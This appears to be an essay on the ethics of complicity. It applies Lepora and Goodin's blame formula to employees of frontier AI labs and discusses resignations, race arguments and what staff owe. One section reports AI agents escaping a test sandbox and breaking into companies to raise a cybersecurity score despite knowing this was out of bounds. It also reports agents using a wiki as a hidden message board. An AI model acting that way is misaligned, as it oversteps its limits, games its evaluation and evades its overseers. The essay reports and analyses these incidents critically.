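- Contribution has six parts: how central the act was, how close it came to the wrong in the causal chain, how hard it was to reverse, when it took place, whether the contributor helped to make the plan, and how far she adjusted her actions to carry the plan out.
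- Shared purpose is the extent to which the contributor has the wrongdoer's aims, how strongly she holds them, and how much they guide her.

Centrality is the factor we can come closest to calculating. We list the ways the wrong could happen, weight each by its probability, and find the proportion in which the person's act is necessary. Suppose a company could finish a model in three ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a particular engineer is necessary only in the last, where the company fails to replace her in time. Her centrality is 0.2. Thompson's excuse from alternative cause therefore lowers her centrality but does not reduce it to zero.

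The score can still be very small. Suppose again that any 2,900 of 3,000 staff could finish the model. Each person is necessary only if exactly a hundred of the others drop out, which is unlikely. The legal test counts all 3,000 as causes, but their centrality can differ because some people are harder to replace than others. Like Thompson's degrees of responsibility, these scores are not shares of a fixed total, so two indispensable people each have a centrality of 1.

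The philosopher Gillian Brock, who applies the theory to shoppers who buy goods from sweatshops, quotes the book on how two of the factors combine. As Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, reports, Lepora and Goodin multiply contribution by badness. Their example is a postman who delivered mail for the Nazis. He contributed very little, but the Holocaust was so bad that his blame might still be quite high. They also hold that a person with no responsibility has no blame, which fits multiplying by responsibility as well. The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives a complete equation:

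blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The passages Brock quotes confirm that Lepora and Goodin multiply badness by contribution, but not that they add shared purpose, so any result that depends on that addition is less certain.

### Three jobs at a lab

The scores in this example are invented. Suppose a frontier lab does wrong by exposing the public to a catastrophic risk in order to stay ahead of its rivals, and that this wrong has a badness of 100. Responsibility and contribution are scored from 0 to 1, and shared purpose from 0 to 10.

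| Role | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Pro tanto blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trains models | 0.9 | 0.10 | 2 | 9.0 + 1.8 = 10.8 |
| Safety researcher | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 | 4.0 + 0 = 4.0 |
| Office manager | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

The safety researcher scores highest on responsibility because she knows the most about the danger. The engineer is somewhat keen to beat the company's rivals, and the office manager slightly so.

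The most disputed number is the researcher's contribution. Her tests may lead the company to fix a dangerous model, but they may also give executives and customers the confidence to go ahead with one. If her contribution is above 0.108 instead of 0.04, she is more blameworthy than the engineer. The equation leaves out any improvement she makes to the model's safety, because that belongs to the later question of whether her work is justified overall.

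The ranking also depends on the engineer's responsibility, since she drops below the researcher if it falls below one third. She cannot lower it that far simply by avoiding the subject, because the test includes what she should have known. People will also disagree about shared purpose, because nobody at the company wants a catastrophe, but setting it to zero for everyone does not change the ranking.

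If we raise the badness to 1,000, the engineer scores 91.8, the researcher 40 and the office manager 5.5. The order stays the same, but the office manager now has more than half the blame that the engineer had before. If we lower the badness to 10, the scores become 2.7, 0.4 and 0.55, which puts the office manager above the researcher because the equation does not multiply her mild enthusiasm by badness. It is hard to see why sharing the purpose of a minor wrong should count for as much as sharing the purpose of a terrible one. Either the second half of the equation needs to include badness, or the scale for shared purpose must already take it into account.

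### When a complicit act is right overall

Someone deciding whether to take a job needs to know more than that she would bear little blame. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* points out that a person who is still deliberating wants to know whether becoming an accomplice would be justified, not merely whether she would have an excuse.

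Lepora and Goodin think a complicit act can be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Oskar Schindler made armaments for the Nazi regime and, by employing Jewish workers in his factory, saved more than a thousand of them from almost certain death. In their view, he was complicit but acted rightly, because his contribution to the war effort was still bad but the lives he saved outweighed it. They prefer this description to the claim that someone with pure intentions does nothing wrong by helping wrongdoers.

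A person who joins a lab to make it safer could offer the same justification, but she would have to expect her work to remove more risk than it adds, including any risk from making the company faster or more respectable. She would also need to have no other way to do that good. If she could do equally useful research at a university, without helping to build the models, her work at the lab would not justify her complicity. She would also have to consider who would otherwise have taken the job when weighing both the harm and the good. If an equally careful researcher would have filled it, she contributes less to the harm, but less of the good depends on her being there.

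The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published three commentaries on the book, and two of them bear on this justification. One, Henry Shue's *Complicity and torture* (2017), concerns the book's other main case, a doctor whose patient is being tortured. Lepora and Millum had already argued in *The Tortured Patient* that such a doctor should sometimes treat the patient even though this makes the doctor complicit. Shue accepts that complicity can be right if it lessens the wrong that victims suffer, but doubts that a doctor could achieve this under the CIA's methods of psychological torture. These methods aim to make the prisoner regress to a compliant state, so the doctor cannot rely on what the prisoner says he wants. The authorities would not let one doctor get to know the prisoner, and they control the doctor too completely for him to do anything that the torture regime does not require.

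In their reply (2017), Lepora and Goodin welcome all three commentators' cautions. They answer Shue's first point by saying that a doctor who ignores the prisoner's request because the prisoner is no longer competent to make it abandons him to his torturers. The refusal might even reinforce the torturers' message that he is a helpless child, which would make it complicit too. This answers the point about consent well, but it does not show that the doctor has any freedom to act, which matters more for the comparison with AI. A lab has nothing like a torturer's control over its staff, but a safety researcher who can neither delay a release nor publish her results has little justification for staying.

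In the book's account, a person compromises only when she has to choose between her own principles. Jonathan Marks warns in *The ethics of compromise* (2017) that this focus on the person who compromises may lead us to neglect the people affected by the deal. He is also concerned about secret settlements with oil and gas companies, which may conceal threats to public health. An AI researcher who keeps quiet about a dangerous test result in return for more time to fix the problem would be making a similar deal, because the public would lose the chance to object even if she kept to her own principles.

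In the third commentary, *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin*, Calain (2016) praises the book's precision and connects it with research showing that aid workers often face ethical challenges, some of which leave them with a distressing sense of complicity. On Lepora and Goodin's view, even the right choice can involve contributing to a wrong, so this distress is not evidence that the workers chose wrongly.

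### Whether the formula measures blame

Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as an aid to decisions. In his review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Hugo Slim calls the resulting framework "a bit clunky" but thinks it will help people work through their options. The formula does not measure amounts of blame, because blame has no unit and the equation leaves open how to combine the six parts of contribution into one number. The engineer's 10.8 and the researcher's 4.0 therefore do not show that the engineer is 2.7 times as guilty as the researcher.

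Besides ordering the questions, the formula commits its users to claims they might want to deny, because it multiplies the factors. One is that a tiny contribution to an enormous wrong can deserve more blame than a large contribution to a small wrong. Anyone who thinks the postman is only slightly blameworthy has to reject this claim.

In a later work, *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan separate what a person is to blame for from how much she is to blame, which helps to explain the disagreement. Perhaps the postman is to blame for his part in something enormous, but only to a small degree. A single score cannot express this. It makes the office manager's blame grow without limit as the imagined catastrophe gets worse, even though her conduct is the same. It seems more plausible that a worse catastrophe would give her more reason to find out what her company is doing, and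 that her degree of blame would depend on how she responded.

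## Leaving, staying and joining: AI lab employees in 2025 and 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, and "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon left the industry altogether. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake.

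Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him asking researchers whether to put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning as he did.

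Two of his colleagues publicly agreed with much of the warning while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

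Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. In his post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says that there is a double-digit chance of AI destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important role in this.

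These men disagree about the danger much less than their choices suggest. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, while the other three took jobs meant to make them safer, so the same estimate of the risk could be a reason for him to leave and for them to stay. But like the New York mayor in Thompson's example, Coxon is still responsible for the work he did before he left, including any part he had in models that the companies still use.

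Many more employees had already spoken collectively in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that staff at several labs published on 28 July 2026. It warned of a real risk of AI progress outrunning human understanding and control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress deliberately. These tools would make it possible to slow down later, but the signatories did not promise to slow down now. According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,324 signatories a few days after publication. They included Marks, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

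### Whether anyone has done wrong yet

An accomplice must contribute to someone else's wrongdoing. Exposing people to a risk may wrong them even if the harm never comes, so lab employees could be accomplices even though no AI catastrophe has happened. Suppose a man points a revolver with one of its ten chambers loaded at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, but it doesn't fire. He has plainly wronged her, even though she is unharmed, because he risked her life without her consent. If Hubinger's estimate is right, the AI industry is doing something similar to everyone alive.

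A one-in-ten chance of extinction is far larger than the risk a driver imposes on pedestrians, and no public body has approved it. We do not usually think drivers wrong pedestrians, who also never agreed to be endangered, but the risk from any one journey is tiny, most pedestrians benefit from traffic, and governments set speed limits.

No company could ask eight billion people individually, and a rule requiring this would forbid much ordinary technology. A more reasonable rule would require the decision to come from institutions that answer to the people at risk. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to endanger everyone alive in this way, and Coxon said much the same. The July letter's signatories appealed to the US government, which answers to about 4 per cent of those people, although they asked it to support an international effort.

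The companies' best defence is that they reduce the total risk. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest to stop a larger fire, and the villagers they protect have little to complain about, even if the smaller fire puts them in some danger. Carlsmith thinks only this kind of defence could succeed, because the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. A builder therefore has to appeal to the likelihood that someone else would build it anyway. But firefighters have public authority to decide which strip to burn. If a company did lower the risk, that would answer the complaint that it endangers people, but people could still object that the decision was not the company's to make.

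Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *one resignation turned the embers*, considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. If he is right, the labs are imposing a much smaller risk than Hubinger believes. But Hubinger could not defend himself with Lambert's estimate while believing his own higher one, because recklessness depends on the risk a person believes he is taking.

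### One person's share

One employee's share of this risk depends heavily on how we measure it. The numbers here are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. There is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, which makes 800 million expected deaths.
2. One company's 10,000 staff are together the source of the whole risk. Divided equally, this comes to 80,000 expected deaths each.
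3. Suppose instead that rivals would proceed anyway, so that closing the company would lower the risk only from 10 to 9.9 per cent. This would prevent 8 million expected deaths.
4. If one resignation does a ten-thousandth as much as closing the company, it prevents 800 expected deaths. If the company immediately finds an equally good replacement, it prevents none.

The figure of 80,000 is a share of a fixed total, and Thompson and Kutz both reject such shares as a measure of responsibility. Someone deciding whether to resign should use the marginal figure, because it estimates what her resignation would change. But it is a poor measure of blame, because using it would excuse anyone with a willing replacement, as the excuse from alternative cause does. And 800 expected deaths is not a trivial consequence of staying in a job.

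Perfect replacement is also unlikely. The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues that an employer who offers someone a job probably expects that person to do it better than the next candidate, and that the labs' high salaries suggest a shortage of talent. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, repeats one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since and never included most of a lab's staff, but such scarcity means that the people most central to the work can least plausibly call themselves replaceable.

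### The race argument

The marginal figure can also change sign if a company makes the world safer by competing. Suppose somebody will build superintelligence whatever this company does, and the risk is 15 per cent if only its rivals try. If the company joins in, it has an even chance of finishing first, and its own system would carry a 5 per cent risk. The total risk is then the average of the two, 10 per cent. By competing, the company has prevented 400 million expected deaths, and a ten-thousandth share of the credit is 40,000 lives.

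But a new competitor may make the others hurry. If its presence raises the risk posed by a rival's system from 15 to 25 per cent, the total risk goes back up to 15 per cent and the company has not reduced it. If the rivals become more careless than that, the company has increased the total risk. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more cautious company, which also gave OpenAI another company to race against. Nobody knows whether the added caution or the added competition has the larger effect, and the people best placed to estimate this own shares in the companies involved.

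A company that races only to keep out worse rivals should be willing to slow down if those rivals do. There is some evidence that Anthropic would be. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in June 2026 it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing. After Coxon resigned, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei's essay on pacing ruled out a halt to training. The commercial incentives that Marks mentions are also a problem for the race argument, because they would remain even if every rival became responsible.

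Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing. Some decision theorists think that if the labs' leaders reason in similar ways, they will tend to reach the same decision. Each leader should therefore choose the policy they want all the labs to follow, which would mean that Anthropic should stop racing.

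Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they would not join even a coordinated slowdown. Their decisions do not depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic would be using, so Anthropic cannot expect them to stop when it does. He concludes that Anthropic need not shut down unilaterally now, though he thinks a time may come when it should.

This reply is weaker today than when he wrote it. Senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI have since signed the same letter about pacing, which suggests that their decisions might be correlated. The reply still applies to any company, in China or elsewhere, that would press on regardless, but it gives the American labs much less justification for racing one another.

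### Whether a good job can exist at a harmful company

Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm on balance, but his decision to join does not rest on this, since a company may do harm overall while one of its employees does good. He accepts that someone who joins a harmful institution should by default expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing, but thinks that the particular job can outweigh this. He also recognises that a job with good consequences might still be wrong to take. He replies that the safety researchers he knows at companies he considers worse than Anthropic seem to him to be acting rightly. This argument is weak, because people tend to think well of their friends.

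He concedes that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey the document he is helping to write. If so, improving the document would do little to reduce that danger, and he would need to justify his job by its other benefits, including what he learns there.

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether to work at a frontier lab, his answer is always no. He thinks most safety work at the labs enables or excuses further scaling without solving the hard problems. His example is training on human feedback, which researchers developed to make models behave but which also made chatbots marketable. He is especially doubtful about engineers who say they are more careful than whoever would replace them. They have to assume they will not speed the company up, will make its models safer, and could do nothing more useful in policy. An engineer might be ordinary at building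 models and exceptional at making them safe, but she would need some evidence of both.

In 2025, participants in another exchange compared lab staff with tobacco workers. The comparison weakens the defence that someone else would do the job anyway, since few people would think better of a cigarette marketer for that reason. It is also relevant to safety researchers, because tobacco companies employed chemists to design filters that reassured smokers without making smoking safe. But the comparison doesn't account for the race between AI companies. If a company can truthfully claim that humanity's survival might depend on whether it or a competitor develops advanced AI first, its staff have a reason to be there that tobacco workers lacked.

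Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, also thinks nobody should work for the labs. One reader thought this advice overstated and probably harmful. Another drew two hypotheses from her argument. The first is that people underestimate how much money and prestige will change their judgement. The second is that they overestimate their influence on colleagues compared with their colleagues' influence on them. The second is hard to dismiss, because a new employee is one person among thousands. It is less of a concern for Carlsmith than for most recruits, because he published his views at length before he joined, so others can check whether they change.

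80,000 Hours takes a position between Carlsmith's and Rogero's. Its advice, last updated substantially in 2024, depends on the role. It recommends considering jobs in safety research, governance and information security, even at a company that increases danger overall. It considers scaling up models the work most likely to hasten dangerous AI. It warns against jobs in sales, fundraising, communications and human resources unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leadership, because these jobs mainly help the company succeed. It cites the same feedback technique as Rogero but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. Marks's job is among the easiest to defend under this advice, while Coxon's old job is among the hardest.

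### What employees can still claim not to have known

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked testing environment. The agents reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A reader of Lambert's essay quotes the outside investigators' finding that the agents knew the break-in was out of bounds. Lambert writes that OpenAI did not know about some of the hacks for weeks.

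Before the disclosure, an engineer in another part of OpenAI could honestly have said she had no idea its models would do this, but nobody at a frontier lab can say so now. Like Thompson's drilling executive, lab employees don't need to predict the particular mistake. They can now foresee that a model under pressure to score well may break out of a test, and that its makers may be slow to notice.

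The break-in is weaker evidence about extinction. Lambert argues in Interconnects that the agents were pursuing their assigned task and that the labs can learn to prevent such incidents. An employee who agrees with him knows the facts and draws a different conclusion from them, so she is not pleading ignorance. Whether this excuses her depends on how honestly she has examined the evidence.

Staff can also be ignorant because their employer withheld information. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. Employees who had not heard about it have a good excuse for not acting, and the people who decided not to disclose it are more responsible as a result.

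### What those who stay may owe

Someone who justifies her job by the good she can do from inside has to try to do that good, most obviously by speaking up. If she never uses her influence, she has contributed to the company's work without the benefit that was supposed to outweigh her contribution.

Rogero doubts that insiders make good whistleblowers. He argues that labs will keep crucial information for senior staff, that a whistleblower gets only one chance, and that there may be no single piece of evidence alarming enough to convince outsiders. Coxon's case partly counters these doubts. Coxon was not senior and revealed no secret test result, but paddo argues that his warning spread because people still inside the labs confirmed it. If so, Hubinger and Marks helped it spread in a way that would have been harder if they had left, and Coxon's resignation gave them the occasion.

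Signing the July letter was a much smaller contribution. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so most signatories at those companies risked little. Disagreeing with an employer can be much riskier. By early October 2026 OpenAI had fired three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that people there had become afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts as they had before. If they are right, junior staff have a better excuse for silence than they had in July, but the executives who control the penalties for speaking do not.

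An employee can also refuse a particular task. An engineer who thinks a training run is reckless can decline to work on it, tell her manager why, and carry on with the rest of her job. One refusal may only pass the work to a colleague, but the Brookings essay argues that a small number of committed employees can influence development because labs find them hard to replace. Refusing openly matters because some of the options Griffin described for developers, such as quietly doing the work badly, could leave a dangerous system less safe than before.

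Employees who stay may also owe an account of what would make them leave. Carlsmith has given part of one. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as he wants to, and if he comes to think joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and go. He does not name a test result or company decision that would make him leave. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has been a little more specific. Speaking only for himself, he said he would not want to help build an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he thought his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish. That is reasonable, but the signs are likely to be unclear, and an employee who waits for certainty may never see her condition for leaving met.

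Such conditions became a practical matter in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources were not a survey, so the report does not establish how many employees hold each view. But an employee who believes that training should stop but keeps training models needs a better justification than hoping that someone else will decide to stop.

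Some staff were debating whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. An employee who resolved to leave if her company released a model she considered unsafe would therefore be choosing the wrong condition. A useful condition would have to cover training and internal use, and she would have to be able to tell when the company had met it.

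She would also do well to settle it before she has much to lose. Elmore's reader suggested that lab employees live well below their salaries, keep friends outside the company and state publicly what would make them reconsider. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for now, but acknowledged that they could bias his judgement and that he might later give them up. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. A decision to hold back a dangerous model could now cost the company's employees a great deal of money.
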